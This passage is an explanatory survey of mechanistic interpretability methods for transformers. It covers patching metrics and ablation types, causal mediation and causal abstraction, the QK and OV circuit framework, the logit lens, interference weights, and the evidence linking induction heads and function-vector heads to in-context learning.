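Patching results also depend on the metric. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, so Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference. But a patch that damages the model can also raise the logit difference by lowering the wrong answer's logit, so they advise checking each answer's logit separately.

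### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Ablation removes a part's contribution, and an experimenter has to put something in its place. The three usual choices can give different results.

| Type | Replacement | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Zero may be far from any normal value |
| Mean | The part's average over many inputs | The average may never occur in practice |
| Resampling | The part's value on another input | The result depends on the input chosen |

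If a neuron's activation is always between 9 and 11, zero ablation removes a constant of about 10 that later layers may rely on, so the model could fail even if the neuron carries no useful information. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only the variation. But if a neuron is at 0 on half of all inputs and at 20 on the other half, its mean is 10, a value that later layers have never received. Resampling always supplies a value that the component really produces. It is the same operation as noising, and it can add misleading information from the other input while removing the original information. Lakretz and colleagues used zero ablation, so their finding that the damage depended on the subject's number is especially useful. General disruption would have harmed sentences with singular and plural subjects alike.

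Some experimenters corrupt the original prompt by adding random noise to its embeddings instead of using a second prompt. The best-known example is ROME, a 2022 study of factual recall. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapped words in GPT-2 XL, patching groups of neighbouring MLP layers. With noise, the patching effect had a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as with swapped words. In GPT-2 small, noise made a head that helps with a task appear to hinder it. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state unlike any that real text produces, and they recommend swapping words.

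### Gender bias in GPT-2

Two groups introduced this kind of experiment to language models in April 2020. (Others had altered an LSTM's internal states in 2018, using probes to choose the changes.) Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, based theirs on mediation analysis, a method from medical statistics that separates direct from indirect effects. If a drug causes headaches and patients then take aspirin, some of the drug's effect on their health may come indirectly, from the aspirin. In a language model, the prompt corresponds to the drug and a neuron or attention head to the aspirin.

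After "The nurse said that", their example model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. To measure how much of this change passes through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes with "man", which is the same method as activation patching, though they used a different name. To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" and held the neuron at its "nurse" value.

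The experiments on attention used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and copied attention weights from a version ending in "he". Changing ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads was enough to match the effect of changing all 144, and the first six selected were in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so ten heads that increase it can match the total for all 144, in which some heads partly cancel others.

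Vig and colleagues also added up the effects of changing each head individually and compared the sum with the effect of changing all the heads at once. The two differed by at most 11.3%, which suggests that the heads work mostly independently. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one part at a time can't establish that independence.

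Patching one part of a model at a time can miss interactions between parts. Suppose an earlier part has activation *a*, a later part has activation *b*, both are 0 on the original prompt, and the later part normally copies the earlier one. Patching the earlier part gives *b* = *a*, and patching the later part leaves *a* = 0. In both cases, a model that outputs *b* behaves exactly like one that outputs *b* + *a*(*b* − *a*). Setting both activations at once distinguishes the two models. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, for example, the outputs are 3 and 5. Kadu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on two connected heads in GPT-2 small. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the later one's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. Reusing the single measurement was therefore safe in that case, though they describe the result as exploratory.

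### Causal abstraction

The other group wanted to know whether a network follows a particular algorithm. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) studied a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, if children are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers. Without the "not", the inference is reversed, so if they are holding flowers, they are holding plants. A simple algorithm solves every example in their dataset. It determines which of the two nouns is more general, stores the answer in a variable, and reverses it if the sentence contains "not".

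If BERT does the same, one of its internal vectors should serve the same function as that variable. The researchers copied the vector at one location from one example to another, which they called an interchange intervention. If the two examples had opposite noun relations, the model's answer should flip, and otherwise it should stay the same. They tried every pair among 2,678 examples, about seven million swaps.

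The largest set they found in which every swap behaved as predicted had 98 examples, less than 4% of the data, so the word "partially" in the paper's title is fair. They calculated that random effects would almost never produce a set even a quarter of that size, but random effects are a weak baseline. Larger sets may exist, since the search was not exhaustive and covered all pairs at only one of 36 candidate locations.

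In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) gave the method a formal basis. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of its variables corresponds to a location in the network, and if intervening on the variable has the same effect as intervening on the location. Their example is a network that adds three digits, *x*, *y* and *z*. The hypothesis is that the network stores *x* + *y* at a location L, then adds *z*. If this is right, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 when it runs on (1, 2, 3) with the contents of L copied from a run on (4, 5, 6).

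That number is not the correct answer to either problem, so predicting it is a strict test. If L held the complete sum, the output would be 15, and if it held only *x*, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. In all three cases, ordinary patching would show that L affects the answer, and by how much. Causal abstraction also requires the researcher to state in advance what L represents and how the network uses it. The prediction must hold for every pair of inputs, here a million ordered pairs, and the researcher must test the algorithm's other variables in the same way.

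Real networks don't fully meet this standard. On a harder set of inference problems, BERT answered 88% correctly and an LSTM 46%. For each network, Geiger and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples it had answered correctly and looked for the largest subset on which every swap had the effect the algorithm predicts. BERT had a substantial subset for nearly every variable, and the LSTM's were much smaller. On the examples outside these subsets, BERT may be doing something else entirely. Probes detected one of the variables at almost every location examined, but swaps showed that it was used at only a few. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extended the theory and measured how closely an algorithm approximates a network by how accurately it predicts the effects of swaps.

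A failed test can mean that the algorithm is wrong or that the researcher has matched its variables to the wrong locations in the network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that answers every input correctly but fails the test under one such matching. A researcher can then try more flexible matchings, such as one that looks for a variable in a mixture of many neurons. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) warns that a matching may be so entangled that it offers little insight into the network, so causal abstraction needs a limit on how complicated the matching can be.

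## How attention heads decompose into readable parts

Patching and interchange interventions test a model on chosen prompts. The weights are the same for every prompt, so reading them directly could also explain the model's behaviour on untested text. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published a way to do this for small transformers with attention heads but no MLP layers. They rewrote the equations of models with zero, one and two layers so that every term connects input tokens to output logits.

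Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that much of the algebra was already known. Dong and colleagues, for example, had derived the same expansion into paths while studying what attention networks can express. Anthropic's contribution was to use this algebra to reverse engineer trained models.

### The logit lens

Another acknowledged precursor is the 2020 post *interpreting GPT* by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist. The unembedding matrix, $W_U$, turns the final residual stream into logits. In the post, nostalgebraist applied it to the residual stream after each of GPT-2's layers, skipping the remaining layers.

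In the 48-layer version of GPT-2, the resulting predictions tended to progress from nonsense to plausible kinds of word and then to the final answer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the predictions included "oreceptor" before they reached "oregressive". When a passage repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the top prediction only in the last few layers.

The method works because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, which encourages all the layers to use the same coordinates but doesn't guarantee it. As nostalgebraist noted, a model could rotate the stream at every layer and still compute the same answers, but the early readings would then be meaningless. In the post, nostalgebraist also warned that the stream holds information that doesn't show up as a prediction of the next token.

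The first worry proved correct in later models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which the logit lens yields nothing interpretable before layer 21, and proposes training a separate correction for each layer. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates an activation's average effect on present and later outputs over a thousand prompts. However, *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* found that the logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

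The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to the running total in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues instead applied $W_U$ to each contribution to that total, which required separating the heads from one another.

### Splitting a layer into heads, and a head into two circuits

Standard code doesn't treat heads as separate parts. Each head *h* produces a short result vector $r^h$, the weighted average of its values. The code stacks these vectors into one long vector and multiplies it by a single output matrix. But anyone can cut that matrix into blocks, one for each head:

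$$\begin{pmatrix} W_O^1 & W_O^2 & \cdots \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} r^1\\ r^2\\ \vdots \end{pmatrix} = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + \cdots$$

The right-hand side is a sum with one term per head, so the heads in a layer work independently and add their outputs to the residual stream. Implementations use the stacked form only because it is faster to compute.

The next step is to follow one head. Let $x_j$ be the stream at position *j*, and let $A_{ij}$ be the weight with which position *i* attends to position *j*. The head's value there is $W_V x_j$, and its output matrix is $W_O$. Averaging the values and multiplying by $W_O$ are both linear, so their order makes no difference:

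$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j.$$

The attention weights come from comparing a query $W_Q x_i$ with a key $W_K x_j$. Leaving out a constant scale factor, the score is

$$(W_Q x_i)^{\mathsf T}(W_K x_j) = x_i^{\mathsf T}\,(W_Q^{\mathsf T} W_K)\,x_j.$$

The four matrices therefore appear only as two products, $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\mathsf T} W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The first determines which positions the head attends to, and the second determines what it copies from them. Queries and keys have no fixed meaning, since doubling every query and halving every key would leave the attention scores unchanged.

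In the first layer, $x_j$ is just the embedding of a token (ignoring position). Writing $W_E$ for the embedding matrix, we can express both products in terms of tokens:

$$\text{QK circuit} = W_E^{\mathsf T} W_{QK} W_E, \qquad \text{OV circuit} = W_U W_{OV} W_E.$$

The QK and OV circuits are each a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. A QK entry shows how strongly one token attends to another. An OV entry shows how much attending to a token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token.

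### A one-layer model as a sum of paths

A model with no layers embeds the current token and converts it directly to logits, so its whole computation is $W_U W_E$. It has no information about earlier tokens, so it can at best learn which token usually follows the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

Adding one attention layer adds one term per head. If $t_i$ is a vector with a 1 for the token at position *i* and zeros elsewhere, then

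$$\text{logits}_i = \underbrace{W_U W_E\, t_i}_{\text{direct path}} + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\,\underbrace{(W_U W^h_{OV} W_E)}_{\text{OV circuit of head } h} t_j.$$

Path expansion starts with the model written as a product, with one factor for each stage, and multiplies it out into a sum with one term for each route from an input token to the logits. The attention weights are the only non-linear part, so fixing them at their values from one run makes the logits a linear function of the tokens.

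As an example, take a vocabulary of three tokens, "the", "cat" and "saw", in that order, and a model with one head. With invented numbers, suppose its weights multiply out to

$$\text{direct} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&2\\ 1&0&0\\ 0&3&0 \end{pmatrix},\quad \text{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&2.08&0\\ 0&0&0\\ 0&0&0 \end{pmatrix},\quad \text{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 5&0&0\\ 0&5&0\\ 0&0&5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the direct and OV matrices, columns are input tokens and rows are next tokens. In the QK matrix, rows are attending tokens and columns are the tokens they attend to.

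The last token of the prompt "cat saw the" is "the", so the first column of the direct matrix adds 1 to the logit of "cat". The first row of the QK matrix gives scores of 2.08 for "cat" and 0 for "saw" and "the". Since $e^{2.08}$ is about 8, the softmax assigns weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The OV matrix raises the logit of each attended token by 5 times its attention weight.

| Next token | Direct path | Head | Total |
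|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| cat | 1 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 5 |
| saw | 0 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |

The direct path alone would give "cat" a probability of 58%, and adding the head raises it to 98%. We can read the reason from the tables without running the model. The token "the" attends to "cat", and attending to "cat" promotes "cat" as the next token.

### Skip-trigrams and their errors

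Elhage and colleagues call this kind of pattern a skip-trigram. It consists of an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token, as in "cat … the cat". Any number of tokens may come between the first two. They looked for skip-trigrams in real models by searching the QK and OV circuits for large entries.

Most of the behaviour found in the heads was copying. Some heads could copy a word even when the tokeniser split it. " Ralph" with a space before it was one token, but without the space it became "R" and "alph", so a head at "R" would attend to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". Other patterns encoded knowledge. If "Israel" appeared earlier in the text, a "K" made "nes" more likely to come next, as in Knesset, the name of Israel's parliament. A few heads attended mainly by position, for instance to the current token or the one before.

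The tables also predict mistakes. Suppose a head helps with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", say with weight 0.5, and its OV circuit makes "keep" promote both "mind" and "bay", say by 4. The head then adds 2 to both "mind" and "bay" after either word, so it also promotes the wrong phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". It can't avoid this because the OV circuit receives information only about the token being attended to, which is "keep" in both cases. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models, though they didn't measure how much the errors hurt performance.

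Two heads could avoid the mistake by handling one phrase each. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains that this stops working when more skip-trigrams share the same earlier token than there are heads, and that the model may then spread them over several heads in superposition.

Skip-trigrams describe a head only approximately, because the attention each token receives depends on the other tokens in the context. Suppose we add a fourth token, "#", to the three-token vocabulary. "The" attends to "#" with a score of 5, and the OV entries for "#" are all zero, so attending to it adds nothing to any logit. On "# cat saw the", the attention on "cat" falls from 0.8 to about 0.05, so the head adds 0.25 to the logit of "cat" instead of 4. Two heads can use this effect to detect whether exactly one of two tokens appeared earlier, which no sum of skip-trigrams can do. Elhage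 and colleagues mention in a note that attention depends on every earlier token, but their claim that skip-trigrams can simply be read off the matrices understates the effect of this dependence.

Size is another obstacle, since one OV circuit has 2.5 billion entries when the vocabulary is about 50,000 tokens. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a large database, in which they know how to look up any entry but no one can keep all the entries in mind.

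### Testing whether a head copies

A summary statistic can replace some of this searching. An eigenvector of the OV circuit is a weighted mixture of tokens that changes the logits of the same mixture in proportion when a head attends to it. The eigenvalue is the factor of proportion, so a positive eigenvalue means that the mixture promotes itself. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, summarises the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ as

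$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}.$$

The score is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive, and it is close to 0 for a random matrix. In the three-token example every eigenvalue is 5, so the score is 1. Using eigenvalues this way, Elhage and colleagues judged that 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model copied to a significant degree, which agreed with their inspection of the tables.

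They also warned that the test can mislead. Consider an invented OV circuit for two tokens:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4\\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has eigenvalues 3 and 1, so it gets a perfect score on the eigenvalue test, yet attending to the second token lowers that token's own logit by 1. Checking the diagonal entries reveals this problem. But the eigenvalues always have the same sum as the diagonal entries, so the two tests don't provide independent evidence of copying, even when they agree.

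A single score can also hide a mixture of functions. Adhikari trained a one-layer model with two heads to identify which of two names a prompt had not repeated. The eigenvalues show that one head simply copies. The other head's OV circuit has some positive eigenvalues and some complex ones with negative real parts, and its output mostly raises the right name relative to the wrong one. In larger models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that copy a blend of gender, number and tense from nearby words. This helps with pronouns and verb forms but isn't copying in the narrow sense.

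### How heads in different layers combine

Heads in a second layer take their input from a stream that already includes the output of the first layer. An earlier head can affect a later one in three ways:

- **Q-composition** changes the later head's query, so what the current position has gathered from elsewhere affects where the head looks.
- **K-composition** changes the keys, so the head can choose an earlier position by information that another head has copied there.
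- **V-composition** changes the values, and with them what the head copies.

K-composition lets a model find a word by what came before it. Suppose a first-layer head copies each token to the next position. In "the cat saw the", the position of "cat" then also records that "the" came before it. A second-layer head at the final "the" can attend to "cat" because it follows an earlier "the", and make "cat" a more likely next token. Heads that do this are called induction heads, and they don't need a skip-trigram specific to "cat".

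V-composition has a simpler form. Expanding the logits of a two-layer model gives terms with attention pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and matrix $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$, where $h_1$ is in the first layer and $h_2$ in the second. Each term behaves like an additional head, which the framework calls a virtual attention head. For example, two heads that each attend one token back make a virtual head that attends two tokens back. The number of virtual heads grows quickly with the number of layers. GPT-2 small, with 12 heads in each of 12 layers, has 9,504 virtual heads made from two real ones.

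To find which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues measured how far the directions one head writes to overlap with those another reads from. For K-composition, the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\; \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Q-composition uses the transpose of $W_{QK}^{h_2}$, and V-composition uses $W_{OV}^{h_2}$ in its place. If the first head writes only to dimensions that the second ignores, the product is zero and so is the ratio. If each head uses a single direction and the two match, the ratio is 1. Random matrices also overlap a little, so the researchers subtracted the value expected by chance.

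Their original figure for a two-layer model showed only one kind of significant composition, K-composition between a single first-layer head and several second-layer heads. They later published a correction because their software had reordered the matrices in the product to save time. This reordering preserves the nonzero eigenvalues but not the Frobenius norm, so the figure showed the wrong quantity. The corrected figure still shows the K-composition, but the model is less simple than the paper had claimed, because two of the second-layer heads also draw on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens.

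A separate experiment supports the claim that V-composition mattered little in this model. The researchers first saved every attention pattern and held the patterns fixed in later runs. In the second run, they recorded each head's output but added zero to the stream in its place, which left only the direct path. In the third, they added the recorded outputs, which no other head had influenced. Comparing the third run with the intact model measures the combined contribution of all the virtual heads, which was small. The experiment does not measure Q- and K-composition, because fixing the attention patterns preserves their effects.

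Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) show in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* that, even when the software computes the norm ratio correctly, a few directions with large weights can dominate it, and it changes when someone rescales the weights without changing what the model computes. Their projection kernel uses only the angles between the sets of directions that two heads use. In a two-layer model, it clearly picked out both expected connections between two previous-token heads and the strongest induction head, while the norm ratio was high for only one. In GPT-2 small, the two measures rank most pairs of heads similarly, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the ones an analyst would investigate, the correlations drop to between −0.25 and 0.19. The projection kernel ignores how strongly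 a head uses each direction, so it could overrate a connection that carries very little, and neither measure shows what a head does on real text.

### MLP layers and normalisation

The framework's main limitation is that it leaves out MLP layers, which hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues estimate that it covers less than the remaining third, because many attention heads exchange information with MLP layers. Path expansion requires multiplying out brackets, which a neuron's non-linear function prevents. With ReLU, for example, inputs of 3 and −2 give 1 if they are added first, but 3 if ReLU is applied to each separately and the results are added.

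The expansion can still reach a neuron's input. If $W_I$ holds the neurons' input weights, then $W_I W_{OV} W_E$ gives each token's effect on each neuron when a particular head attends to that token. This is useful only if we know what the neuron represents, and the Anthropic team had little success finding neurons they could interpret.

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to complete modern models by fixing every non-linear quantity at the value it takes on a given input. This gives an exact linear description of the model's computation on that input. But each new input requires a new description, so the method lacks the main advantage of reading weights, which is that the description isn't tied to one input.

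Layer normalisation is a smaller difficulty. It subtracts the average of the stream's entries, divides by their spread, and applies learned scales and offsets. Everything except the division can be folded into the neighbouring weights. Elhage and colleagues treat the division as a factor that rescales every path through a given layer. This factor varies with the text, which makes it hard to compare the importance of paths through different layers.

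Heads may not be the right units either. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) split a small model's weights into learned components and found that the components involved in computing values were not confined to particular heads. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains the attention patterns produced by queries and keys in terms of learned features instead of tokens.

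### Weights that the model would be better without

Path expansion multiplies the matrices along a path to produce virtual weights, which directly connect distant parts of the model. A large virtual weight may be part of a circuit or just a side effect of compression. For example, when five features share two dimensions as a pentagon, the interference described earlier gives each feature a virtual weight to its neighbours, whether or not those connections are useful. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these side effects interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general.

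In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson demonstrated interference weights in a trained transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Their model had one layer, four heads, an MLP layer and 2.9 million parameters, and it represented a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens in a 256-dimensional residual stream. They omitted normalisation and replaced the MLP with a transcoder (a second network trained to imitate it using sparsely active features) plus a correction for the transcoder's errors. Multiplying the weight matrices together gave about 331 million virtual weights.

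The model could complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". Yet the largest weight on the direct path from "IN" was to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affected the output, it made the prediction worse. The connection runs directly from token to logit, so an imperfect transcoder can't have caused this.

Turner and colleagues gave each weight two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much removing the weight would change the model's output probabilities. Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because contributions from other paths usually overrode it. When they ranked the weights by effectiveness, plausible upper-case continuations came out on top,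 with "T" first and "E" second.

A weight's size did not reliably show how much it mattered. For one feature that responded to Chinese text, the large weights to Chinese punctuation and characters were helpful. Another feature responded to line breaks in code, but its largest positive weights came from position embeddings. A second route, through attention, almost exactly cancelled these, so an analyst reading the largest weights would have wrongly concluded that the feature tracks position. The most important weights were negative and stopped other kinds of white space from activating the feature.

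Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, equivalent to lowering the typical probability of the right token by 1%. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07, but left about 50 million of the 331 million weights, many times more than the original model had. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, though many only slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate that about 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness, which would still leave some eight million to interpret in a single-layer model.

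They conclude that better filtering won't solve the problem, and that tokens and transcoder features may be the wrong units for describing the weights. A model that appears dense in those units might be sparse in others, such as languages or parts of speech. Until someone finds such units, researchers can avoid many interference weights by studying one prompt at a time, because only the connections between features active on that prompt matter. Olah and colleagues say this was their main reason for developing attribution graphs.

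## Induction heads

Anthropic's researchers found induction heads in their two-layer models. These heads continue patterns from earlier in the same text, so a model that has read "Mrs Dursley" is more likely to predict "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". In 2022 the researchers proposed that induction heads might account for most of what large models learn from their context, a claim that has held up only in part.

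### How two heads copy a pattern

On the sequence A B C A, the circuit works in three steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The position of B now records "preceded by A", and the position of C records "preceded by B".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final A forms a query from the current token. Its keys use the "preceded by" information (an instance of K-composition), so the best match is the position of B.
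3. The head's OV circuit copies the token at that position, which raises the logit of B.

A single standard layer can't do this. A head's score for two positions depends only on the vectors at those positions, and the vector at B's position contains no information about the tokens before it until a head in an earlier layer adds it.

The matching position also has to score much higher than the others. If it scores 5 and every other position scores 0, the softmax over four positions gives B a weight of $e^5/(e^5+3)$, or 98%. In a text of 500 tokens with one match, the weight falls to 23%, and the score would have to rise to 10 to restore it to 98%.

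Other circuits can produce the same behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a version in GPT-2 that uses position embeddings. In the sequence A B … A, an early head at the final A attends to the first A and copies its position embedding. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to B.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, tested how much of the heads' behaviour the simple description captures. Scherlis replaced the attention patterns in two-layer models with idealised ones and compared the change in loss with the change from ablating the head. An exact previous-token pattern recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head, a pattern that attended only to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%. Adding matches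 on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%, leaving about 25% of the head's effect unexplained.

### The test on random tokens

Induction heads are hard to identify from the weights of models with MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues defined them by behaviour. They gave each model a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact repeat. During the repeat, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token in the first copy (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying).

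The test is demanding because the tokens are random. Only the first copy of the sequence determines what comes next, so associations learned in training don't help. In ordinary text, a head that attends to any plausible next word could pass for an induction head. A head that succeeds on random tokens is following a rule that works for arbitrary tokens, even in text unlike anything in its training data. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) counts a head as an induction head if it scores above 0.3. Its sequences are 128 tokens long, so a head that spread its attention evenly over them would score only about 0.008.

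Passing the test doesn't show that a head uses the induction mechanism, so Crosbie and Shutova (2024) call the heads they identify "behavioural" induction heads in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. A high prefix-matching score doesn't guarantee that a head copies, either. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found that two of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in an ordinary one-billion-parameter model suppress the correct token.

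### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, from one-layer attention-only transformers to a standard 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, using snapshots saved during training. They used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones, and measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text.

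In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 means the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training curve had a bump there. One-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

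The changes in individual predictions fit the mechanism. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became much better at completing repeated names such as "Dursleys", but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter". Both earlier uses of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

After the change, the difference stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training, and it was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues found this strange because large models are far better than small ones at learning a task from examples in the prompt. The measure may therefore not capture that ability.

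### Six arguments for a larger role

The 2022 hypothesis covers more than literal copying. It holds that induction heads, including some that match similar tokens instead of identical ones, perform most in-context learning in large models. Olsson and colleagues gave six arguments and rated each as evidence for the word "most":

| Argument | Small attention-only models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
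| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | No experiment |
| The same heads also do abstract tasks | No rating | Plausibility |
| The known mechanism should help with in-context learning | Weak, mechanistic | No rating |
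| Large models resemble small ones in every measurement | No rating | Analogy |

The first argument is that more than 75% of the final in-context learning forms during the phase change, but other mechanisms could be forming at the same time. The change might be when heads in different layers first work together, which would allow many circuits besides induction. The researchers also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, so a coincidence in timing is less surprising for those models.

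For the second argument, they altered the architecture so that each head could mix the previous position's key into the current one:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

Training sets $\alpha$ separately for each head, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. The mixing supplies the "preceded by" information without a previous-token head, so one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with the change went through the transition, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. The intervention is a good one, but it helps any mechanism that needs the preceding token, and the researchers tried it only in models with one or two layers.

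The best evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning comes from ablations. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads one at a time showed that they supply almost all of the in-context learning. In small models with MLP layers, the result is harder to interpret because removing a head can disrupt neurons that depend on it. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their full-scale models, where doing so for every head and training snapshot would have taken a lot of compute.

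The fourth argument rests on heads in the largest model that pass the random-token test but also do something more abstract. One attends to the matching word when the model translates between English, French and German. Another handles lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. The examples are striking, but a few chosen heads can't show what share of in-context learning such heads perform.

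The last two arguments extend the small-model results. A head that looks up similar cases should become more useful as the text gets longer, and a two-layer attention-only model seems to have no other candidate mechanism. Models of every size go through a similar transition, so the simplest guess is that the cause is the same in all of them. Olsson and colleagues considered the whole case circumstantial for large models and noted that bigger models have room for other combinations of heads.

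### Few-shot tasks and function-vector heads

Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives examples of a task. For example, given the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo". Literal copying can't produce this answer because "Cairo" doesn't appear in the prompt.

Two groups had found another mechanism for such tasks, the function vector. Certain heads produce this compact representation of a task, and researchers can add it to another run to make the model do the task without examples. To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt so that its examples become useless. They then replace one head's output with its average over correct prompts and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

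Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads on each measure didn't overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. The two scores were still correlated, and function-vector heads typically ranked at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

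This correlation had confounded earlier experiments. Crosbie and Shutova, for example, ablated the 1% and 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and concluded that induction heads were essential for pattern matching in few-shot tasks. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads without sparing function-vector heads, accuracy on 19 tasks also fell more than when they ablated random heads. But when they spared the top function-vector heads, ablating induction heads in models above one billion parameters lowered accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy sharply. The gap between the effects of ablating the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model both kinds mattered about equally.

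The results were different on the 2022 measure, the gap in loss between early and late tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads affected this gap more than function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models grew. Much of the dispute therefore comes from using the term "in-context learning" for two different abilities.

Şahin and colleagues tested whether induction heads are needed for other abilities to develop, which ablating a finished model can't show. They trained a one-billion-parameter model without rewarding induction. Wherever a pair of tokens had already occurred in the context, they left the second token out of the training loss, which excluded 31.7% of all tokens. After 5,000 steps the model repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model and 93.5% for one trained with the same number of tokens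 left out of the loss at random.

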